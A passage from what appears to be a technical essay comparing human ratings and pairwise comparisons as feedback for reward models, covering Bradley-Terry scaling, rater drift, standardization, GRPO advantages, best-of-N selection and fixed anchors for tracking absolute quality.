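They then calculate Elo scores from the comparisons. Every painting starts at 1,500 points, and the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser. After each pass through the pairs, the program moves every anchor 15 percent of the way back to a target based on its average rating. An anchor that has climbed 100 points above its target, for example, drops by 15. Finally, a curve converts the Elo score *q* into a score between 1 and 5:

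score = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(*aq* + *b*)))

The numbers *a* and *b* are the same for all paintings, and Zhao and colleagues choose them to fit the anchors' ratings.

As a check, they repeated the procedure with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. The two methods ranked the paintings almost identically, with or without anchors. The anchors had more effect on the scores, which differed between the methods by an average of 0.16 points with anchors and 0.28 without.

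This is what the theory predicts, since comparisons alone do not determine the position of the scale. It is weaker evidence that the final scores are correct, because both methods used the same comparisons and anchors. If the experts rated the anchors too high, both methods would give scores that were too high.

### How often the formats disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether ratings and comparisons lead to the same verdict on a pair of answers. Crowdworkers rated answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open language model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Other crowdworkers compared the same answers in pairs and could call a tie. Bansal and colleagues combined three workers' judgments in each format and treated the higher-rated answer as the winner.

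Human raters' verdicts differed between the two formats on 59.4 percent of 500 pairs. Most of these disagreements involved a tie, so the formats favored opposite items in only a minority of pairs. The paper's introduction gives the human figure as 58 percent, but its results tables show that this is the figure for GPT-3.5, which judged 42,000 pairs.

| Verdicts from ratings and comparisons | Share of pairs |
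|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in ratings only | 27.5% |
| Tie in comparisons only | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two formats gave opposite winners in 14.2 percent of pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both gave a winner. A third is high, since coin tosses would disagree half the time.

Much of the disagreement could come from differences between people, because 13 workers gave the ratings and another 13 made the comparisons. (Zhao and colleagues cite the study as if the same annotators had done both.) Bansal and colleagues also checked how often one worker's comparison matched the combined verdict of three others, giving half credit if only one side called a tie, and found 62.7 percent agreement. Ratings and comparisons, scored the same way, agreed 63.1 percent of the time, so changing the format altered the verdict about as often as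 changing the worker. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second combines three workers on each side and so should be less noisy.

Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings of two answers shown side by side. These ratings led to a different verdict than separate ratings did in 58 percent of 500 pairs. This much disagreement can therefore arise between two sets of ratings, without any pairwise comparisons.

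The choice of format also affected which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. Human judges evaluated the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When the judges made comparisons, the ratings-trained model raised Alpaca's win rate by 5.3 percentage points and the comparison-trained model raised it by 11.2. When they gave ratings, the gains were 5 points for the ratings-trained model and 4.3 for the comparison-trained model. A team that uses comparisons for both training and testing may therefore overestimate the advantage of training on comparisons.

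The formats look much more consistent when the same people use both. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated two responses to a prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, then said which was better and by how much. The strength of their preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. However, the judgments weren't independent, because someone who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to prefer the second.

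Even when two responses had equal helpfulness scores, the annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of pairs. People can evidently see differences that a 5-point scale doesn't capture. Such differences may account for some of the ties in Bansal and colleagues' ratings, although their 7-point scale should miss fewer of them.

### Results that favor ratings or neither format

Wang and colleagues studied whether reward models learn better from ratings or from comparisons when the prompts and responses are the same. They tested their models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must give the better of two responses the higher score. Their best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0, and the best trained only on comparisons scored 92.7. They concluded that the format doesn't matter much as long as the training uses all the information in the judgments.

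The model trained on comparisons reached 92.7 only when the training gave more weight to strong preferences. It scored 91.5 with the ordinary Bradley-Terry objective, which ignores how strong each preference is. A model trained first on ratings and then on comparisons scored 93.7, so the two formats seem to provide partly different information.

Wang and colleagues also report higher agreement for their comparisons than for the helpfulness ratings, with weighted kappas of 0.878 and 0.791. This is poor evidence that comparisons are more reliable, because the kappa for comparisons was only 0.489 before the researchers filtered the data. They kept the three most similar judgments of each pair, and removed pairs on which even those three differed widely and pairs with no clear winner. Removing disputed pairs is reasonable when preparing training data, but it guarantees higher agreement.

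In the study most favorable to ratings, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), 16 students rated 800 machine translations from 1 to 5, and 14 others compared the same translations in 400 pairs. The researchers also *standardized* the ratings, expressing each one relative to that rater's own average and spread. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

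Raw ratings had an alpha of 0.23, and comparisons had an alpha of 0.24. Standardizing the ratings raised their alpha to 0.28, a statistically significant improvement, but the difference between standardized ratings and comparisons was not significant.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Standardized ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, after removing inconsistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |
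| Between raters, after removing disputed translations | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Same rater, repeated items | 0.40 | 0.51 |

A later account, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), gives only the figures of 0.51 and 0.39, which appear to favor ratings clearly. These figures come from the eight most consistent of 16 raters in one format and the five most consistent of 14 in the other, with a different cutoff for each. Removing the most disputed translations instead of the raters puts comparisons slightly ahead. Neither filtered result is strong evidence for either format.

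The repeated items test the claim more directly. Kreutzer and colleagues showed each rater 200 of the translations, or 100 of the pairs, a second time in a later section. Raters agreed with their own earlier judgments more often when comparing than when rating, but with so few raters, the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.16).

Ratings also produced a better reward model in this study. A translation system trained with it gained 1.1 points on BLEU, a measure of similarity to human translations, while the system trained on comparisons gained 0.8. But ratings had a similar advantage when the researchers replaced the human judgments with scores calculated by a program. Ratings therefore probably did better because they were easier to learn from with so little data, not because people gave them more reliably. Christiano and colleagues found the opposite on their simulated robot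 tasks, so ease of learning seems to depend on the task.

### Standardizing ratings

Standardizing can remove much of the movement that makes ratings unstable. The usual formula is

standardized rating = (rating − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

Subtracting a rater's average score removes their overall severity. Dividing by the standard deviation of their scores adjusts for how widely they spread them, so that someone who uses only 3s and 4s counts as much as someone who uses the whole scale.

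Standardizing each rater's scores with one average for the whole project corrects for differences between raters but not for changes in one rater over time. Kreutzer and colleagues standardized this way, and the alpha for repeated ratings did not change. Removing changes over time requires a separate average and standard deviation for each rater in each session.

Suppose a rater scores three summaries in week one. The table shows two possible outcomes in week ten, assuming rating = *q* − *s* and no noise.

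| | Quality | Standard | Ratings | Standardized ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week one | 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Week ten: same summaries, stricter rater | 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Week ten: better summaries, same standard | 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 3, 4, 5 | −1, 0, 1 |

In the first week-ten case, the rater has become one point stricter, and standardizing correctly removes the effect of that change. In the second, the summaries have improved by one point, and standardizing removes that improvement too, because the formula sets every session's average to zero whether the change came from the rater or from the outputs.

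Dividing by the standard deviation can also distort real changes. If a more consistent model produces summaries with qualities of 4.8, 5 and 5.2, their standardized ratings are again −1, 0 and 1, so a difference of 0.2 points looks as large as a difference of one point did in week one.

Standardizing is safe when each session contains a similar mix of outputs. In the translation study, the raters judged the same set of translations, so differences between their averages came from the raters. This condition fails when a project's model is improving, because each week's outputs tend to be better than the last.

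Standardizing each week's ratings therefore has much the same limitation as comparing outputs only within each week, and a similar remedy, which is to have raters score some old summaries alongside the new ones. If the new summaries are better, the old ones get low standardized ratings, just as they would tend to lose in bridging pairs.

The formula assumes that a stricter rater lowers or stretches all scores evenly. In the listening tests, weak voices lost more than a point while the best lost nothing, and applying the same subtraction and division to every score cannot completely undo that. Replacing the ratings with ranks would remove the effect if the order of the voices stayed the same, but the analyst would lose the sizes of the gaps between them.

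Pairwise comparisons should therefore have to outperform standardized ratings, not only raw ones, if the data record who gave each rating and when, and if each session includes some old outputs.

### A direct test

A direct test of the claim would repeat both formats with the same raters and the same items after the surrounding outputs had improved.

Kreutzer and colleagues come closest because they repeated items in both formats, but they used different raters for each format and did not improve the surrounding translations. Zhao and colleagues had the same experts use both formats and repeated some items, but the repeats could be as few as ten pairs apart, which is enough to detect carelessness but not a slow change in standards. The repeated listening tests did vary the surrounding quality, and the older voices' scores fell while their order stayed the same. However, these tests used new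 listeners, and nobody compared the voices directly.

The summarization project could run the missing test. Researchers would choose 20 pairs of old summaries, with both summaries in each pair covering the same article, and mix them in with the raters' normal work. Every rater would score all 40 summaries and compare all 20 pairs in week one and again in week ten. In between, half the raters, chosen at random, would work on summaries that improved every week, and the rest would work on summaries that stayed about as good as in week one.

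The second group is needed because people's judgments change even when outputs don't improve, as happened within three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If choices changed equally often in both groups, the improvement in the summaries would not explain the changes.

Half of each group should rate first and the other half should compare first, so that familiarity with the summaries doesn't favor one format. The researchers should also record the time spent on each task, since comparisons might again look better because people worked harder on them.

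The choice of pairs also matters. Raters would almost always pick a brilliant summary over a terrible one, so such pairs would look stable under nearly any change in standards. It would be more useful to choose pairs close enough that raters pick the better summary about three quarters of the time. Some of these pairs should include a summary that is better in every respect, while others should combine an accurate but clumsy summary with a polished but careless one.

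If the claim is right, raters who saw improving summaries will lower their scores for the old ones more than the other group, but their choices will change no more than the other group's. If only the choices between accuracy and polish change, the raters' criteria probably changed. If the ratings don't fall any further than in the other group, standards did not rise, so the experiment provides little evidence about the claim.

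The ratings need two analyses. The first determines the winner of each pair from two scores given in the same week. A shared shift would cancel, as it would in a direct comparison, so ratings might do as well as comparisons. The second compares one summary's week-one score with the other's week-ten score, as can happen when a team pools its data. A higher standard should cause the most errors here. Repeating the second analysis with a correction based on the unchanged summaries would show how many of those errors an analyst can remove.

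Such an experiment could disprove the claim more easily than confirm it. Suppose raters at first pick the better summary 76 percent of the time, and seeing improved outputs lowers this to 64 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, the researchers would need about 420 independent comparisons from each group each week. With 20 pairs, that means at least 21 raters per group, and in practice more, because one person's judgments are not independent of each other.

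Even if the same experiment found no change, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −8 to 8 percentage points. Narrowing it to −3 to 3 points would take about 3,100 comparisons from each group in each week.

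## What comparisons leave out: how good, and by how much

Subtracting one output's score from the other cancels the effect of a stricter rater, but it also cancels any decline in quality that both outputs share. Suppose summary A has a quality of 2 and summary B has a quality of 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater picks A 73 percent of the time. If a fault in the system then lowers both qualities by 3 points, to −1 and −2, the rater still picks A 73 percent of the time. Even a million such comparisons would only estimate that percentage more precisely, without revealing the decline.

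If raters see only current outputs, no design can both be unaffected by shifts in their standards and detect changes in overall quality. A rater's impression depends on *q* − *s*, the output's quality minus the rater's standard, so raising *s* by 3 has exactly the same effect as lowering *q* by 3.

| | Quality of A and B | Standard | Ratings | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2 and 1 | 0 | 2 and 1 | 73% |
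| Both summaries get worse | −1 and −2 | 0 | −1 and −2 | 73% |
| The rater gets stricter | 2 and 1 | 3 | −1 and −2 | 73% |

Average ratings can change because quality changed or because raters' standards did, and the ratings alone don't show which. Still, a 3-point drop gives a team a reason to investigate, even if it finds only that raters have become harder to please. A team that relies on comparisons avoids these false alarms but also gets no warning when quality falls.

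Comparisons do not provide a *scale origin*, the zero point that separates good outputs from bad ones. Because they leave a reward's additive constant undetermined, Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions against treating a reward model as an absolute measure. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) sets the constant by requiring the scores of all items to sum to zero. If the summarization team fitted each week's comparisons separately under that rule, A and B would score 0.5 and −0.5 both before and after the fault, and the average would be zero every week, however bad the summaries became.

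Real declines are rarely this even. If both summaries turned into gibberish, raters would have little reason to prefer either one, and A's win rate would move toward 50 percent. But the same thing would happen if two good summaries became more alike, or if the raters grew careless. So a change in the win rate wouldn't be enough to show that quality had fallen.

### The least bad of N

Developers also use reward models after training. In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model writes N responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. If the reward model learned only from comparisons, a top score means that the response ranked above the others, but it may still be unacceptable.

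Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, measured a version of this problem. They had a small language model continue the openings of movie reviews in a positive tone, and used a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. A continuation counted as acceptable if the classifier rated it more likely than not to be positive. As N rose from 1 to 32, the average true score of the winners improved, but *false acceptances*, where the reward model approved an unacceptable winner, rose from 104 to 210.

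This happens because the response with the highest *estimated* reward is chosen, and each extra response is another chance for the reward model to overrate something bad. If the language model almost never writes anything acceptable for a prompt, most extra responses are bad ones that the reward model might overrate.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a missing origin, because its reward model had one, learned from simulated judges who could reject both responses. A reward model trained only on comparisons would have no basis for refusing any winner, so its users couldn't count its false acceptances. The paper's figures are also hard to convert into rates. Rho and Lee say they used 1,000 test prompts, but they report that 88 percent of approved responses were acceptable at N = 32. With 210 false acceptances, that implies about 1,750 approvals. The doubling is still informative,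 but quoting a failure rate would be unwise.

If a system must return one of N responses, the least bad is the right choice, and only the order of the responses matters. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) illustrates this with four responses whose qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If an AI judge gives all four its top score, the system has to pick at random, for an average quality of about 0.74. A judge that identified only the best response, without assessing whether any was good, would deliver 0.90. The missing zero point matters when the system could instead decline to answer, try again, or pass the request to a person, because returning the least bad response may then be a mistake.

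### Rewards relative to a group

Some training methods throw away the level of the rewards even when the rewards have one. The best known is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which developers use widely to train reasoning models. The language model writes a group of responses to one prompt, each response receives a reward, and training uses

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

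Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four responses get rewards of 1, 1, 2 and 1. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the third response has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. Rewards of 8, 8, 9 and 8 produce the same advantages. *ViRA* (2026) states the general rule that adding any constant to a group's rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. *GRRM* (2026), which applies GRPO to machine translation, points out that training reinforces a translation for beating its group's average, whatever its absolute score.

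A team could use ratings as rewards and subtract the group's mean, and a shift shared by the whole group would cancel much as it does in a comparison. In *AffectOmni*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to interpret emotions in videos, and they remove the absolute level of quality twice. Their AI judge sees all the candidate responses together and scores them relative to one another, and training then subtracts the group's mean. They also give a separate reward for correct answers, but the subtraction applies to the total reward. If every answer in a group is wrong, the accuracy reward is the same for all of them, so it cancels and has no effect on the update.

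Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, argue that this approach suits rewards learned from preferences but goes wrong on tasks with objectively correct answers. Suppose four failed attempts at a math problem get rewards of −3, −3, −1 and −3. The mean is −2.5, so the third attempt is 1.5 above it, and training makes that wrong answer more likely. CoRPO replaces the mean with

baseline = max(threshold, group mean)

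where the threshold is the lowest reward that a correct answer should get. With a threshold of 0, all four attempts fall below the baseline and training discourages them all. Once the group's mean rises above the threshold, CoRPO works like GRPO. Garg and colleagues used both methods to train models that check math and coding solutions. They report that the CoRPO models did better on the subject they had not trained on.

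Rewarding the least bad failure can be reasonable because, as with COACH, subtracting the same baseline from every reward doesn't change the average update. Under either baseline, the attempt that scored −1 becomes more likely relative to those that scored −3. Garg and colleagues treat a baseline mainly as a way to control how aggressive the updates are. Their results are a reason to prefer a threshold where one is available, but they don't show that GRPO usually pushes a model in the wrong direction.

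*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a condition under which the relative signal is enough. It divides the possible responses to a prompt into good and bad and derives, for GRPO,

rate of change of *p* = −η × [*p*(1 − *p*)]² × (*f*(good) − *f*(bad))

where *p* is the probability of a bad response, η sets the speed of learning, and *f* is the average advantage of each kind of response. As long as good responses get higher advantages than bad ones, *p* falls. Their absolute scores don't enter into it.

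The same formula implies that the relative signal disappears when every response is bad, because *p* is then 1 and the rate of change is zero. In practice, another reward may then determine what training encourages. *EFRame* (2025) describes groups in which all the answers are wrong, so a secondary reward for brevity determines the advantages and training encourages wrong answers for being short.

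### A monitor that stays flat

Knowing which output is better is mostly enough for training, but a team monitoring its model also needs to know whether the outputs are still acceptable. Suppose a summarization team has raters compare each day's summaries from two versions of its model, and plots how often the newer version wins. Then a software update starts cutting off every article after the first page, so both versions miss most of the story. If the newer version was winning 73 percent of the time and both suffer equally, the plot stays at 73 percent and doesn't show that the summaries got worse.

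If all the responses got better or worse together, raters would probably notice, but a form whose only question is "Which is better?" has no place to record it. Plotting the advantages from GRPO wouldn't show the change either, because they average zero in every group by construction.

A frozen reward model can detect some declines in overall quality, even if it was trained only on comparisons. If the team uses it each week to score summaries generated from the same prompts, the average score should drop when the summaries lose qualities it learned to reward, such as coverage of the main facts. This works because it effectively compares new summaries with old ones. The model would miss a fault unlike anything in its training comparisons, and comparing two current summaries would still not reveal a decline.

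### Measuring progress in machine translation

From 2007, judges at WMT, the main annual machine translation competition, ranked five translations of a sentence from best to worst. Their rankings were more consistent than the five-point ratings WMT had used before. But researchers couldn't use the rankings to measure how much the field had improved, because ranking the 2012 systems against each other didn't show whether they were better than the 2007 systems.

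Graham, Baldwin and colleagues therefore returned to ratings in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* (2014). Crowdworkers saw one translation at a time and marked on an unnumbered 100-point scale how far they agreed that it was fluent, or that it adequately expressed the meaning of a reference translation. To catch careless workers, the researchers mixed in deliberately damaged translations and discarded the judgments of anyone who didn't reliably score them lower than the undamaged versions.

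The best systems of 2007 and 2012 translated different test sentences, and the 2012 sentences might have been harder. Graham and colleagues therefore ran one current system on both sets and had the workers rate its translations too. The table gives averages over seven language pairs.

| | Fluency | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Best 2007 systems, 2007 sentences | 53.5 | 54.0 |
| Best 2012 systems, 2012 sentences | 58.0 | 56.0 |
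| Current system, 2007 sentences | 64.1 | 65.0 |
| Current system, 2012 sentences | 58.2 | 56.7 |
| Estimated gain, 2007 to 2012 | 10.4 | 10.3 |

The best systems' adequacy scores rose by only 2 points. But the current system scored 8.3 points lower on the 2012 sentences than on the earlier ones, which suggests that the 2012 sentences were harder, so the estimated gain is 10.3 points. Gains varied widely by language pair. Fluency rose by 22.1 points for Czech to English and not at all for English to German.

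The study shows that WMT's yearly rankings couldn't measure progress because no system appeared in both years, but it is weaker evidence that measuring progress required ratings. The 10.4-point fluency gain is the difference between two gaps. The current system beat the best 2007 systems by 10.6 points on the 2007 sentences and the best 2012 systems by 0.2 points on the 2012 sentences. Pairwise comparisons with the current system could have estimated both gaps, though in Bradley-Terry units instead of points.

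Graham and colleagues also collected all their ratings in one study, years after the 2007 competition. Workers had no time to raise their standards between judging the old systems and the new ones, so the study doesn't justify comparing scores that different raters gave in 2007 and 2012. The ratings do give a rough sense of how good the systems were, which a ranking can't. The best 2012 systems averaged less than 60 points out of 100.

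### People who are high or low on everything

Personality tests face the same trade-off. A *forced-choice* test asks which of two statements, such as "I keep my desk tidy" and "I enjoy parties", describes someone better. On a rating scale, a job applicant can agree strongly with every flattering statement. Having to choose between two equally flattering statements prevents this. *On the information obtainable from comparative judgments* (2022) lists this resistance to faking among the main advantages of the format.

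Comparisons cancel an applicant's exaggeration for the same reason they cancel a rater's severity, but they also cancel real differences in overall level. Suppose Ana's true levels are 5 for tidiness and 4 for sociability, while Ben's are 2 and 1. Both are one point tidier than they are sociable, so they are equally likely to choose a statement about keeping a tidy desk over one about being sociable. If the test awards a point to the trait behind each chosen statement, everyone who answers 20 questions gets 20 points in total, so nobody can score high on every trait or low on every trait. An employer would learn that Ana and Ben have similar profiles but not that Ana has more of both qualities.

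A test designer can recover some of this information by reversing one of the statements. If an applicant must choose between "I keep my desk tidy" and "I avoid parties", the choice depends on the sum of the two traits, which is 9 for Ana and 3 for Ben. Ana will therefore choose the tidy desk more often than Ben. But only one of these statements is flattering, so applicants can again guess the desired answer.

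*On the information obtainable from comparative judgments* says that earlier researchers found it very difficult to produce scores that resist faking and are accurate enough for decisions about individuals. Its mathematical results and simulations suggest that a well-designed test can produce such scores. Raters of summaries have no equivalent of the reversed statement, because they always choose the better summary, and a general fall in quality counts equally against both summaries.

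### Small wins and large ones

A team that only wants to choose the better of two models may not care whether their outputs are good in absolute terms. But it still needs a *scale unit*, the size of one step in quality, to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example of two models that differ on three prompts. Model A corrects a critical error in a medical answer, while model B makes minor improvements to the other two answers. If the correction is worth 100 and each minor improvement is worth 0.2, A is far better overall, but pairwise comparisons record one win for A and two for B.

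They prove that no training algorithm that uses only *ordinal* data, meaning which of two responses to a prompt is better, can always find the best available model. The proof needs only two models and two prompts:

1. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better answer to the second.
2. One developer cares more about the first prompt and prefers model 1. Another cares more about the second and prefers model 2.
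3. Both developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so their comparisons are identical.
4. The algorithm receives the same data from both developers and must choose the same model, which is wrong for one of them.

The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a gap from how often raters choose each response, but that frequency measures how easily raters can see a difference, which need not match how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum point out that raters would almost always prefer correct spelling to an obvious spelling mistake, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two improvements would count as equally large.

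The theorem shows that comparisons can pick the wrong model, but not that they usually do. The unit doesn't matter if one model wins on every prompt. It matters when training has to improve results on some prompts at the expense of others, which seems to be common. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a model on comparisons with direct preference optimization, its average fit to the validation examples they tracked improved, but its fit to 27 percent of them got worse.

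A second theorem makes clear which part of the scale a developer needs. Two reward functions, *r*₁ and *r*₂, always agree about which of two models is better exactly when

*r*₁(x, y) = *a* × *r*₂(x, y) + *b*(x)

for every prompt x and response y. The shift *b*(x) can differ from prompt to prompt, so the missing origin does no harm here. But *a* must be the same positive number for all prompts. In the medical example, adding 50 to the reward of both medical answers changes nothing. Dividing both by 1,000 reduces the value of the correction from 100 to 0.1, and model B wins.

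GRPO breaks this condition when it divides by each group's standard deviation, because every prompt then gets its own unit. *ViRA* works out an extreme case in which all 12 answers in a group are correct, but one receives a tiny extra penalty. That answer's advantage is −3.32, however small the penalty. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct has an advantage of only −1, so training penalizes the trivial flaw more heavily than the error.

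Developers can fix this problem by leaving out the division. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), doing so improved both the quality and the variety of responses under a Bradley-Terry-style reward. According to the paper, the division magnifies noise when a group's rewards are close together. But the rewards are still in whatever unit the raters' choices implied, so this fix doesn't teach the model that medical errors matter more than spelling.

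### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum measured the size of improvements directly by asking five labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one. They collected over 25,000 of these judgments, and the labelers estimated that adding an amount to a comparison made it take 6 to 10 percent longer. One labeler valued the improvement from an error message to a full answer about data structures at 6.34. A somewhat more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family" was worth only 0.13.

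Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on these amounts and another on comparisons. On judgments held out from training, the model trained on amounts had 56 percent lower squared error in predicting willingness to pay, though only that model had been trained to predict it. The result shows that the amounts contain a learnable signal that comparisons miss, but it does not show that this signal makes a better assistant.

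Another experiment tested both methods against a more independent measure, which was the labelers' overall preference between two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on amounts favored the preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, and training on comparisons did so in 83 percent. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts matched the labelers' preference far more often. But the labelers had already put a price on each difference, and some may simply have added up those prices to choose a model.

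With ordinary training on the full dataset, models chose the preferred response 51.6 percent of the time when trained on amounts and 51.1 percent when trained on comparisons. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by its value to the labeler, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8 percent. Training on amounts did worse on questions of style, at 55.6 percent against 66.7. This pattern is roughly what was intended, since training on amounts gives up small wins for larger ones.

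These amounts would stay the same if standards shifted equally for both responses, because a labeler pays for the difference between them. But they would change if the labeler began to value a dollar differently. Suppose that in week one a labeler would pay $3 to correct a false claim in a summary and $2 for a clearer layout. By week ten, the labeler spends imaginary money more freely and would pay $6 and $4. If the dataset contains the correction from week one at $3 and the layout from week ten at $4, training would put layout ahead of accuracy. Plain comparisons would record a win for each improvement in either week.

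Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation. This corrects for some labelers being more generous than others, but not for one labeler becoming more generous over time, unless the team calculates a separate standard deviation for each week. Weekly standard deviations have the same drawback as standardizing ratings, because they would inflate the remaining differences once the model had stopped making serious errors. None of Whitfill and Slocum's three data-quality checks involved asking a labeler to price the same improvement again weeks later.

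The amount someone would pay to replace one summary with another doesn't show how good either one is. If a point of quality is worth the same everywhere on the scale, someone who would pay $2 to replace summary B with summary A would still pay $2 if both were 3 points worse.

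## Restoring an absolute level with anchors and a reject option

In *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004), Ulf Böckenholt describes the missing scale origin as the one problem that comparison methods share. He tries to locate the origin by comparing *nested* models, where one is a restricted version of the other.

More sophisticated statistics alone can't recover the absolute level from these comparisons, because raters made the same choices between summaries A and B after both got 3 points worse. Raters have to make a further judgment. They can score some of the items, compare them with an item whose level the team has already fixed, or say whether anything on the screen is acceptable.

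### Borrowing a zero from ratings

*Measuring the intensity of emotions*, a paper on feelings evoked by pictures and other stimuli, describes studies that used ratings to find the zero point of a scale built from comparisons. Participants said which of two stimuli evoked the stronger feeling and by how much. They also rated each stimulus on a scale that started at no feeling. The researchers then shifted and stretched each person's comparison scale to fit the range of that person's ratings.

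Suppose the comparisons put three pictures at 0, 1 and 3, where the choice of 0 is arbitrary. If the participant rated the weakest picture 1 out of 10 and the strongest 7, those ratings set the ends of the scale, and the middle picture's position in the comparisons gives it a score of 3. The zero point depends only on the rating of the weakest picture, so the error is small if that picture evokes almost nothing.

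This works well for emotions because the absence of a feeling is a natural zero that probably means the same thing from one week to the next. Summaries have no such zero, so if a rater's standard rises and the worst summary drops from 2 to 1, the whole scale moves down. The method then brings back the problem that comparisons were supposed to remove.

For some goods, comparing bundles can locate a zero without any ratings. Someone who prefers a mug and a pen to the mug alone must think the pen is worth having. This approach doesn't suit summaries, because a second summary of the same article adds little to the first, however good it is.

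A simpler option, which the emotion paper also mentions, is to include a neutral picture among the items that people compare.

### A fixed output

An *anchor* is a fixed output that raters judge again at later dates. In the study of Chinese paintings, the anchors' ratings set the scale, but an anchor can also work with comparisons alone. Suppose the summarization team has kept an old summary with a quality of 0 and now compares A and B with each other and with that summary.

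| | At first | Both summaries get worse by 3 | The rater gets stricter by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| A beats the anchor | 88% | 27% | 88% |
| B beats the anchor | 73% | 12% | 73% |

Comparing A with the anchor reveals the decline, and a shift in the rater's standard doesn't distort the result because a stricter rater marks down the anchor too. Twenty comparisons a week would usually be enough to detect a fall this large, since A would win about 18 at first and about 5 afterwards.

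An anchor's quality of 0 is arbitrary, but the team can give it a meaning by choosing a summary it considers barely acceptable as the anchor. A new model whose summaries beat the anchor half the time is then barely acceptable too. The team still has to set a standard, but only once, and anyone can reread the text that defines it.

One anchor may be unusual, so it is safer to have several. *Taboo language across the globe*, a study by many laboratories, asked people to pick the best and worst examples of a quality, such as offensiveness, from sets of words. Scores run from 0, for a word always picked as worst, to 1, for a word always picked as best. The mildest word in a list would therefore get a low score even if every word in the list were highly offensive. To prevent this, the researchers added filler words that were representative of the language as a whole. The scores are still not directly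 comparable between languages.

An anchor can also be a system. The organizers of the 2009 Blizzard Challenge included three speech synthesizers from earlier years as benchmarks. King and Karaiskos say in *The Blizzard Challenge 2009* that a system's rank relative to these benchmarks might be comparable from year to year, but its absolute scores are not. They also kept the results of a team that asked to withdraw after the listening test, because listeners had scored every other system in a test that included that team's voice.

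A stored summary never changes, but it covers only one article. An old model can summarize today's news, so raters can compare it with the new model on the same material. But the old model may be worse at today's news than it was at last year's. The Blizzard benchmarks had this weakness, since they had to synthesize new sentences each year.

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used fixed references to check a reward model in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020). Their labelers compared a language model's summaries with human-written summaries of the same posts. As training pushed the model harder toward high rewards, its summaries beat the human ones more often at first and then less often, even though the reward model predicted that they would keep improving. If the labelers had only compared the most heavily trained versions with one another, they could have missed the decline.

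### When the anchor falls too far behind

An anchor becomes less useful as the model moves away from it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one comparison provides about the quality gap is

information = *p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the better output wins. If the outputs are equally good, a small change in quality noticeably changes how often each one wins. If one output already wins 95 percent of the time, further improvement can hardly show.

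| Gap in quality | Chance that the better output wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed to match 100 between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 127 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 238 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 553 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | about 3,760 |

The standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(*n* × information), where *n* is the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, it is 0.2 units if the outputs are equal and 0.47 units if they are 3 units apart.

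A team whose model keeps improving should therefore add a new anchor before the old one becomes useless. Suppose the model is now 6 units better than the original anchor. In 100 direct comparisons, there is a 78 percent chance that the anchor loses every time. That result would show that the new summaries are much better, but it would put no upper limit on the gap. If the team has kept a second anchor halfway between the original anchor and the current model, it can use 50 comparisons to measure each half of the gap. The standard error for the total is then about 0.94 units, compared with about 2 for comparing them directly.

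Adding links can make the total less precise, because each link adds its own error. With the same 100 comparisons spread over six links of one unit each, the standard error rises to 1.35. As with bridging pairs, the total is also unreliable if raters' criteria have changed between links.

### Linking exams from different years

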